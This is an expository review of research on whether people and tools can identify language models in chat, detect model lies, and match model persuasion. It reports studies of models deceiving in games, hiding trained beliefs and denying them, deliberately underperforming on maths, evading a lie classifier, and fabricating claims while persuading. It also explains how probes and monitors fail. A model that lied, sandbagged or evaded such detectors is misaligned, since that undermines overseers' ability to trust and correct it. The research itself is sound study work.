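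### Does a longer conversation help?

Jones and Bergen tested whether a model would slip up in a longer conversation. They gave 205 new online workers 15 minutes per game and did not let them stop early. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona, and it won 89 of 150 games.

This score is lower than GPT-4.5's, but the two models differ, so the extra time may not be the reason. Llama gives a cleaner comparison because it played both versions with the same kind of judge. It won 90 of 139 short games and 84 of 151 long ones, a drop from 65% to 56%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. Tripling the time may have helped the judges a little, but it didn't let them reliably identify the machine.

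Other evidence also gives little sign that longer conversations help judges. Within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages weren't more accurate. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had people distinguish real social-media conversations from simulated ones, and found no significant effect of length (*p* = 0.36). The choice of model mattered more there too, and people did worse against Llama 3 70B than against GPT-4o. Ten more minutes of small talk doesn't help a judge much, because small talk is what models do best. Conversations that last for hours or weeks could still be different, since a model would have to stay consistent for much longer.

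### Programs that read the same chats

The five-minute chats contained far more evidence about who was human than the judges used. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could identify the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The human judges had been right in 54.6% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right in 89.4% when it read only the witnesses' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%.

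The programs differed most when the machine had a persona.

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human judges | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona misled the language models much as it misled people, but it hardly changed GPTZero's accuracy. Hager and colleagues attribute this difference to the features of the text each program uses. Detectors like GPTZero estimate how probable each word is given the words before it, and text that a language model could easily predict probably came from one. Slang and an introverted manner change a reader's impression, but apparently leave enough of these statistical patterns in place for GPTZero to detect.

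GPTZero picked out the human only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. ELIZA's clumsy replies are obviously mechanical, but they don't resemble text from a language model. GPTZero is thus better described as a detector of language models than of machines in general, and it might miss a new kind of model.

The 89.4% figure overstates even a language model's ability to detect machines, because the detector compared two conversations and knew that exactly one of them involved a machine. When it had to classify witnesses one at a time, its accuracy fell to 77.4%. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 accounts on a website belong to machines, and that the detector is right 77.4% of the time about both machines and people. It would flag about 39 machines and 215 people, so about 85% of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

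The best detectors also had the advantage of being newer than the models they judged, and may have seen text from those models in training. Hager and colleagues did not test whether they would do as well against the models of 2026. But a simpler check suggests that the signs are real. A small language model trained on labelled pairs was right 78.5% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, while a classifier that only counted the witnesses' words was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The signs therefore seem to lie in how the words fit together rather than in which words the witnesses use.

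### A model against a person's own friends

The judges in the studies so far talked to strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether a model could pass for somebody the judge knows. In their Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players, a friend and someone pretending to be that friend. The three discuss a set topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, such as what the friend gave the judge for their birthday, because the answers would quickly reveal which player is the real friend.

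Ten groups of three friends first played without any machine. The judges identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 56.7%, which is not distinguishable from guessing (*p* = 0.58). People apparently recognise even their friends poorly in writing when they can't ask the obvious questions.

The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality test, a description of his writing style, a short autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from his private conversations. Before each reply, the program searched the archive for the 50 extracts most relevant to the chat and added them to the prompt. Twenty of the lead author's friends took part in pairs, without knowing that a machine was involved.

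In the first test, the system and one of the friends both imitated the author, and the other friend had to judge which one was the author. The judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. In the second test, the system played against the author himself, and the judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. As Wellyanto and colleagues say, neither result is distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.34 and 0.26).

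The experiment had too few rounds to reliably detect a modest difference from an even split. To reach the usual 5% significance threshold, a score had to be at least 9 to 1 in ten rounds or 15 to 5 in twenty. If the true rates are 70% and 65%, the researchers would have needed about 47 rounds of the first test and 85 of the second to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A comparison with the games among friends points the other way. Human impersonators beat the real target in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), while the system beat the real author in 7 of 20 (35%). This gap could also easily be luck (*p* ≈ 0.56), and the groups and targets differed. The author also had to keep up two chats at once while playing against the system, which may have made him seem less like himself. So the study doesn't show whether the model or a friend is the better impersonator.

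The interviews are more informative about how the system failed. It copied the author's habits but overdid them. One friend noticed too many emojis, and another noticed that "Yo bruh" had come up three times in the same format. The system also summed up the discussion in neat paragraphs and didn't push back when a friend called it incompetent, which the author would have done. The prompt may have contributed to these failures, since it included an instruction to stay on topic. The model repeated itself even though the prompt also included a rule against repeated messages.

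### Friends and strangers look for different things

In *IMPersona* (2025), Wellyanto and colleagues had people chat for three minutes with either a friend or a model imitating that friend, then say which it was. The best version, which was trained further on the friend's own messages and had a layered memory of the friend's life, fooled judges 44.4% of the time. Judges chatted with only one or the other, so how good this score is depends on how often they accepted the real friend as real.

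*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared friends and strangers as judges. The researchers used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitations of the volunteer from a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. Some imitations were trained further on the messages, some looked up relevant messages before answering, and some did both. Judges ranked the volunteer's real answer to a question and the five imitations' answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had only a basic profile.

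Friends ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any imitation. Strangers preferred imitations from a model that looked up old messages but had no further training, the kind that did worst among friends. Fluent answers full of plausible detail can therefore convince strangers without sounding like the volunteer to people who know them.

The further training mostly improved tone and brevity in everyday chat, while the look-up mostly helped with questions about opinions. When asked about films, a trained version answered briefly in the right style, while an untrained one mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* but in a less personal voice.

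Guo and colleagues report tiny *p*-values, including one below one in ten million for the strangers' preference. These overstate the certainty, because the many rankings come from a handful of judges and all concern one volunteer. The judges also ranked single replies, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions. Unlike players of the Personal Imitation Game, they didn't have to work out who was who from a conversation about an elephant, which may be why friends succeeded in this study but barely beat guessing in the game.

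### The colour of the wall

The best evidence that people can learn to spot machines in chat comes from *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of middle schoolers at a summer camp. They played a game called DoppelBot, in which three students and three bots chatted under code names and each bot pretended to be one of the students. After 100 seconds of chat, the students voted on whom to remove, and a majority vote removed that player. Each game had up to three rounds, and at the end the screen showed which players were bots.

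Each bot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. It first decided whether to reply to a message, then wrote a plain answer, then rewrote that answer to match the student's earlier messages. On day 2, the students filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the researchers gave these worksheets to the bots. The bots' messages were closer to the students' on day 2 than on day 1 by four measures of similarity.

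The students still caught the bots more often, and the share of votes that went to a bot rose from 79.3% to 86.7%. The rise alone could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but a more detailed analysis of 215 votes found that students started day 2 with better judgment.

These percentages overstate how well students identified bots. A student who votes at random for one of the other five players will pick a bot 60% of the time in the first round. Each student could also easily spot the bot claiming to be them, and so could always cast a correct vote by naming it. The hard part was to identify the other two bots and agree on a target. The figures therefore can't be compared with those from the three-party test, where a random guess is right half the time.

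The students' play changed more clearly than their scores. Random or chaotic messages fell from 37.7% of their messages on day 1 to 9.0% on day 2, while messages that tried to exploit something the bots couldn't know rose from 3.0% to 15.4%. One student typed "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Everyone in the room could see the wall, but the bots had only the text of the chat. Others asked for a full last name, or how many people were in the chat. A bot answered six, though the students knew only three players were people.

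A question about the wall of the room works because the judge can check the answer and the machine can't look it up. A judge can't check a stranger's answer about the weather without seeing out of the stranger's window, and so has to accept anything plausible. The question about the wall stops working once somebody gives the machine a photograph of the room.

Another student told the others not to answer any questions. Every round began with a question that all players were supposed to answer, and the bots tended to answer first. If the students stayed silent, anyone who spoke was probably a machine. This strategy requires the people in the chat to cooperate, but they don't need any knowledge of AI or skill at reading style.

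Schumacher and colleagues conclude that practice made the students better. To check that the bots hadn't become easier to catch, two researchers read the full transcripts and tried to identify the bots. They got 91.9% right for day 1 and 92.3% for day 2, so the task was about equally hard for them on both days. But the researchers lacked the students' knowledge of one another. One student pointed out that the bots constantly announced hobbies everyone already knew about, which real friends don't do. The worksheets gave the bots more such facts to announce. This may have raised the bots' computed similarity to the students while making them sound less like the students to their friends.

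Language models judged these games poorly. The best of them, GPT-4o-mini itself, scored 0.684 on a measure that combines missed and false identifications, while calling every player human would have scored 0.651. Schumacher and colleagues compare this with the students' 86.7%, but the tasks are very different. The models had to classify each player from the text alone, while a student had to name one bot and already knew which player was copying them.

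### People who expect no machine

In nearly all of these experiments, the judges knew that a machine might be present. If Levine's truth-default theory is right, people who haven't been warned will rarely notice a machine.

The Personal Imitation Game comes closest to testing this, because the author's friends didn't know they were chatting with a model. After the games, Wellyanto and colleagues asked them whether any player might have been an AI, and 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. That number may be too high, since the question was leading. The researchers also didn't measure how many people would have said the same after a game with only human players.

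Warned players do better in some other studies. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a game by Jannai and colleagues in which over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, then guessed which it was. Players recognised the bots 60% of the time. The models and chat lengths differed between the studies, so this result can't show how much a warning helps. Researchers would have to run the same chats with warned and unwarned people to measure that.

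The friends in the Personal Imitation Game also knew that one of the players was an impostor and read every message with that in mind, whereas someone who gets an ordinary message from a friend's account has no reason to look for an impostor. But the friends assumed that the impostor was a friend, so many of the 13 correct verdicts against the system may have come from people who had no idea that it was a machine.

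A warning can also lead people to mistake humans for machines. Some students playing DoppelBot took correct spelling and grammar as signs of a machine and voted out classmates who wrote properly. One student removed two humans in the first game, one for spamming the chat and the other because "The human was talking like an AI."

Judges' suspicion also affects how much a transcript reveals. The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment tried to trip up the witnesses with odd questions, and Hager and colleagues point out that the transcripts may reveal more than an ordinary conversation would. A detector may be less than 89.4% accurate on friendly chats where nobody has tested the machine, even if the same model is writing.

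## Can people or tools tell when a model is lying?

Knowing that a speaker is a machine doesn't reveal whether it is telling the truth. People who question two language models, one of which may lie, pick out the deceiver only slightly more often than chance. Programs do better in several tests, either by counting features of the text or by reading the numbers inside the model, but they often fail on kinds of lies their designers didn't prepare them for.

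### Two suspects and eight questions

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which the suspects are two agents built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In one of its three cases, somebody has sent an insulting email from a science festival's account. The player may ask each suspect up to four questions, and neither suspect sees the other's conversation. At the end the player shuts one of them off, and the prompts give both agents the aim of surviving. The innocent agent is instructed always to tell the truth. The guilty one may lie, but it can also answer truthfully when that seems more convincing.

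Visitors to an Italian science festival played the game in Italian over three days, without training. They finished 415 of the 467 games they started and named the guilty agent in 235 of them, or 56.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Luck alone would rarely produce a margin this large (*p* < 0.01), but it is still small, and the true rate could be from 52% to 61%.

Asking more questions didn't help, since players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Most players asked both agents much the same questions, which made no clear difference either. Those who accused an agent outright were right in 50.6% of games, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, a gap just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* ≈ 0.06). Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds, and that accusing an agent gives it a chance to deny the charge persuasively. Players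 did worst (46.7%) in a case where the guilty agent impersonates an innocent superhero, though the differences between the three cases could be due to chance.

### The rule that beat the players

The guilty agent's answers did differ from the innocent agent's. Candussio and colleagues compared 2,269 answers from the finished games.

| Average per answer | Innocent agent | Guilty agent |
|---|---|---|
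| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging expressions, such as "perhaps" | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns these four measures into a probability that an agent is the guilty one. They split the games into five parts and tested the formula on each part after fitting it on the other four. It identified the guilty agent in 75.6% of games, 19 percentage points above the players. Question marks carried the most weight, followed by hedges, and length carried the least. A simpler rule, always picking the agent with fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time, a lead over the players small enough that it could be due to chance.

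The players therefore missed evidence that was available to them. Candussio and colleagues point out that they mostly probed the agents' claims, while the best signs were in how the agents answered. But the formula drew on about 330 solved cases to classify each new one, and a first-time player had seen none. Because the game reveals the guilty agent after every verdict, people might improve with practice, as the DoppelBot players did.

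It is less clear that the formula detects deception. The prompts for all three cases tell the guilty agent to divert certain questions. In two cases, it is told to divert the question of what it was doing at the time of the crime, which many detectives would ask first. An easy way to divert a question is to ask one in return, which is the sign the formula relies on most. The innocent agent has instructions to explain anything it leaves out. The formula may therefore have learned to recognise an instruction to dodge, which another deceiver might not have.

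The test games also used the same model and three cases as the fitting games, so 75.6% is an estimate only for GPT-4.1 under these prompts. Fitting the formula on two cases and testing it on the third would show whether the signs carry over to a new story.

### Lies by people and lies by models

Both suspects in RogueAI are machines, so the game can't show whether models lie better than people. Testing that would require the same judges to rate lies by models and by people. No such experiment seems to have been published, at least in the machine-learning literature.

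Judges in the older lie-detection studies were right 54% of the time on average. They judged one speaker at a time, which is harder than choosing between a liar and a truth-teller. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, the same judges would pick the liar out of a pair about 56% of the time. The RogueAI players scored 56.6%, so there is no sign that GPT-4.1 was harder to catch than a human liar. The comparison is rough, because the players could question their suspects and most judges in the older studies could not.

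The closest study to a direct comparison used software to judge whether stories were true. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and Meta's Llama 3.3 to rewrite short personal stories so that true ones read as invented and invented ones read as true, without changing their meaning. A classifier that could tell true stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy scored each version. The writers saw the result after every attempt and had up to ten tries. The final analysis covered 223 people and 278 runs of Llama.

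| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie read as the truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story read as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama was far better than people at disguising lies, but it may not have understood how lies differ from truths. Its rewrites had more of the features that the classifier treats as truthful, whether it was asked to make a story sound true or false. People changed these features in opposite directions for the two tasks, which suggests that they had some idea of the difference. When Llama was asked only to paraphrase the lies, with no mention of deception, 35.4% passed as true, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when it was told to make them sound true. Much of its success therefore came from rewriting alone.

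No person judged whether these stories were true, and Llama was disguising somebody else's lies, so the result doesn't show that a model's own lies would fool human readers. A better experiment would put people and models in the same role, such as the suspect in the email case, and have judges question both by text without knowing which was which. It would need several of each, since speakers differ so much. Detecting a gap of ten points between human and machine suspects would take about 390 verdicts on each kind.

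### Reading a model's internal activity

A researcher with access to a model's internals can examine more than the text the model writes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 40 layers, each list has 5,120 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple formula applied to one of these lists. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

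score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

where the *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is a constant. A high score means "deceptive". To find the weights, researchers run the model on examples that they have labelled honest or dishonest, and choose the weights that best separate the two. The probe doesn't change the model. It works only if the difference between honest and dishonest text shows up in the activations in a consistent way.

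In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested probes on a text version of the game of that name, with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave the models only the rules, without telling them to lie or suggesting how. They trained one probe on ordinary factual questions, after telling the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Such probes had AUROC scores above 95% on the game. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive statement higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50%. The probes scored as high even when they read only the deceptive statement and not the reasoning before it.

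The probes may have detected a role rather than a lie. An impostor's prompt includes its role, and the activations at every later word can carry that information. A probe trained to separate "pretend to be dishonest" from "pretend to be honest" might respond to any model playing a dishonest part, even when the model says something true. In the first version of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's study, one probe scored 0.96 at recognising deception but 0.90 at recognising lies, which fits this explanation. They plan to study games without such role labels.

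Each model got two Elo ratings from the same games, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, rise after a win and fall after a loss, and change more when the result is unexpected. An impostor rated 100 points above the average crewmate should win 64% of the time. In 810 games among 11 models from early 2025, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were clearly the best impostors, but smaller models played crewmate about as well as they did. The published version covers 18 models and reports that those trained by reinforcement learning, in which successful behaviour earns a reward, are comparatively better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

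The crewmate rating is a poor measure of detection because crewmates can also win by finishing their chores without identifying anyone. Impostors can also win through well-timed kills. The ranking doesn't compare models with people, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso listed a human baseline as future work when they presented the study.

### Blind tools and working probes

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The researchers placed models in the sixth round of an invented game resembling Secret Hitler, as the secret leader of the fascists, and had the other players demand to know which side the model was on. All 38 models lied at least once. That threshold was easy to meet, since some models had as many as 30 chances, but the researchers still got plenty of lies to examine.

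DeLeeuw and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine language models playing a game. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model then labels each feature, for example as "deception and betrayal". When Google's Gemma lied in the game, most of the features with labels about deception stayed inactive, and only one about secrecy responded reliably. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 while it played, but it kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas with the same method did stop it from mentioning them.

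Both sets of results can be true because the tools work differently. Researchers train a probe on examples of honest and dishonest answers, so it can use any pattern in the activations that separates the two, even one spread over many features with no obvious meaning. A feature labeled "deception" may respond mainly to text about deception, such as a spy novel, and stay inactive when the model lies about its own role. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong. They call current safety tools blind in their paper's subtitle, but the experiments in the main text test features and don't include a linear probe.

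A tool may detect lies without being able to prevent them, because the feature it measures may track lying without causing it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two features that were good at detecting deception in the game Among Us, but changing them didn't make the model lie less, which agrees with the other study.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. In a separate test, they gave Llama 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and the overall pattern of features separated answers in which it traded from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most concerned securities regulation and code for executing trades, so the differences may simply reflect whether an answer carried out a trade. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

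### When training instils the lie

Probes are usually trained on lies that models were prompted to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether probes also catch models that learned to lie in training. They built 13 models, each with a hidden belief or habit that it denies. One treats its user as a woman. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, it uses feminine endings and explains why in its private reasoning. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it says it doesn't know.

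Cooney and colleagues tried an existing linear probe and one of their own, which reads the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?". They also tried a classifier based on how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

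| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The existing probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But its balanced accuracy was no better than chance, because the cut-off for calling an answer a lie was in the wrong place. The researchers had set the cut-off so that about 1% of ordinary chat answers would trigger an alarm. In practice, someone has to choose a cut-off before knowing which answers are lies, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector.

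GPT-5.5 Pro did much better when it read the models' private reasoning as well as their answers, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured this method, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. Lies would be harder to detect this way if a model left its hidden belief out of its reasoning.

Larger probes with more varied training data have since recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, using activations from several layers and many words at once. They tested the probes on seven kinds of model from Cooney and colleagues' study and one of their own. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for two with a secret about the user's gender, and only 63% for one that deliberately underperforms at maths.

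Much of this accuracy could be achieved without a probe. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes", regardless of which it would have said. This check had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their most flexible probe.

The failure on the maths model is hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal in that conversation, so its denial may not have been a lie. When they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, AUROC rose to 93%. Their explanation is reasonable, but a similar one could be given for almost any miss. Cooney and colleagues point out that testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes, and that finding this out is itself a kind of lie detection.

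### What text alone can't settle

If two models write the same sentence denying a hidden goal, but only one is telling the truth, a detector that uses only the text must classify both denials the same way. Hollinsworth and colleagues built such a pair of models, and their probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC above 99%. The same problem arises in Mafia, where "I'm a bystander" can be true or a lie depending on the speaker's role.

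A detector usually has more than one sentence to work with, though. If an agent claims to have finished a task and the log shows that it didn't, the text is enough to detect the lie. When Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for agents secretly pursuing a second task, the best monitor that read only their visible actions had an AUROC of 97.7%, one point below the best probe. Text is much less useful when nothing in the record contradicts the speaker. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models that did well on other collections of lies performed close to chance on arguments where lying depended on the writer's beliefs rather than the accuracy of the claims. Language models called most of these arguments truthful, treating factual accuracy as a sign of honesty.

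In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model used as a monitor flagged 88.9% of the answers that most human readers considered deceptive. This agreement doesn't show that the monitor and the readers were right, because nobody knew which answers really were deceptive and both could have made the same mistakes.

A secure detector also has to work against a deceiver who is trying to beat it. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, Llama rewrote lies to get them past the classifier. More than half got past after the first rewrite, before Llama had received any feedback on its own versions, and about nine in ten did within ten attempts. The signs that gave away the guilty agent in RogueAI look just as easy to remove, since someone could prompt it to write longer answers and stop asking questions. The claim that text-only lie detection isn't secure enough therefore holds when a deceiver has a reason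 to evade it and the facts aren't on record.

Probes haven't yet proved secure either. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade a detector. They also found that the published results for an earlier probe depended on a mistake in setting its cut-off. Correcting the mistake reduced the share of lies the probe caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, with 1% false alarms. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies don't normally give to people who use their chatbots.

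Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to recognise statements a model believes are false, and deliberately left out true but misleading statements. Even a perfect detector of false statements would therefore miss Ruth's remark about Paul and most of the vague talk in Milkowski and Weninger's games.

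## Are models better than people at persuasion and manipulation?

In text chats between strangers, recent language models change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do. This evidence is far stronger than the evidence that models hide a role better than people, because the main experiments had thousands of participants and proper human baselines. But the models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much and how quickly they can write, which does little to help a player hide a role.

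Persuasion differs from hiding a role because a persuader can be open about its aim, and a player with a secret role may do better by going along with others than by arguing, as the accommodating wolves did in Werewolf. But persuasion starts to resemble hiding when the persuader conceals something that matters to the listener, which people usually call manipulation. The persuader might conceal that a claim is false, that the conversation has a purpose, or that a friendly stranger is a machine.

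### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between people who chatted with that persuader and the control group, adjusted for their earlier ratings. The models were two versions of Claude Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were prompted to rely on information.

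| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the coaching experiment alone, while the others pool three experiments. All five are too large to be luck.

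All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching was another eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point could be due to chance. The best of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 4 points below the models' average.

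In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the model an extra 21.3p, about three times as much. More people gave something after talking to the model, and those who gave donated more.

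These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers usually work by speaking, so they couldn't use some of their skills in the experiment, and a friend or doctor might do better than any of the people tested. The effects also shrank over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the models 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

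### Volume and speed

A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the models down and had them write messages about as short as the debaters'. These restricted models did as well as the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the models', which rules out all but a small lead for either side.

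The restriction made the models 4.2 points less persuasive and cut the number of checkable claims they made from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the models were not significantly more persuasive than people. The researchers conclude that models are more persuasive largely because they supply more information.

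Their conclusion fits the results, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a rapid series of long messages also leaves readers less time to think of objections. In that case, the models' lead would come partly from overwhelming people instead of informing them. The chat program also widened the gap in speed. The human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply or copy and paste text, whereas a real campaigner can paste in prepared answers.

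Participants rated the restricted models 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted ones on a 100-point scale. In this kind of chat, writing at full length makes a model more persuasive but less human-like. The same trade-off would arise in a game of Mafia, where an agent that posted 294 words at a time would immediately attract attention.

### Does persuasion come at the cost of accuracy?

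*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A persuader who succeeds by making many claims has little reason to check them. In the study, 19 models talked to 76,977 people about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The study had no human persuaders for comparison.

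One of these methods, a prompt to supply facts and evidence, made models 27% more persuasive than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on psychological techniques worked less well, and some, including one that appealed to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Using personal data to tailor the arguments to the listener, as many people fear models will do, added less than one point.

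The experiment also tested a prediction from *Artificial Influence* (2023), which argued that a machine could draft many replies and send whichever seemed most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the best of at least 12 drafts. This added 2.3 points for two open models the team had trained for conversation, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. The commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

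The trade-off with accuracy does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation may run out of good evidence and start making false claims. The 2026 experiments fit this explanation, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A persuasive model also need not be unreliable. Some models in those experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

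In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the restricted models would have lost 7.5 points by leaving out 25 claims, but they lost only 4.2. This suggests that extra claims have diminishing returns, although the two studies used different models and issues.

As in the lie-detection studies, people mostly failed to notice falsehoods in a stranger's messages, so the models lost little credibility by making false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

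### Steering people towards wrong answers

None of this shows how models compare with people when both are trying to mislead. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Each quiz taker chatted with a persuader who had secret instructions to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for.

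The first experiment compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 354 human persuaders. A later experiment tested DeepSeek V3 but recruited no new human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared the model with the people from the first experiment on the same two kinds of question.

| Persuader | Advice followed when truthful | Advice followed when deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
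| People | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| People, on the questions comparable with DeepSeek's | 89.8% | 28.2% |

When the advice was truthful, Claude had a small lead over people, but it stopped being significant once Liu and colleagues removed the easiest questions. DeepSeek's lead wasn't significant. When the advice was deceptive, both models beat people by a clear margin. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of their answers right. This fell to 62.4% when a person gave deceptive advice and 55.1% when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much.

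Claude was better than people at persuasion in general, by about as much when its advice was truthful as when it was deceptive. The gap in percentages makes models look especially good at deception only because quiz takers would have given most of the right answers anyway, so truthful advice had little room to improve their results. Odds, the chance of following the advice divided by the chance of rejecting it, are less affected by this ceiling. On the questions that were neither very easy nor very hard, the odds of quiz takers following Claude's advice were 1.54 times the odds for people's advice when the advice was truthful, and 1.64 times when it was deceptive.

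Both the human persuaders and Claude made things up. One quiz question asked whether Darwin made his voyage on the Beagle, and the persuaders had to argue that he didn't. One human claimed that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier, which the boat builder had named after his favourite breed of dog. Claude wrote that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship and claimed to remember this from a history of science class, which also suggested that it was human. This was assigned deception, since the prompt told Claude that its partner had agreed to a game in which lying was allowed.

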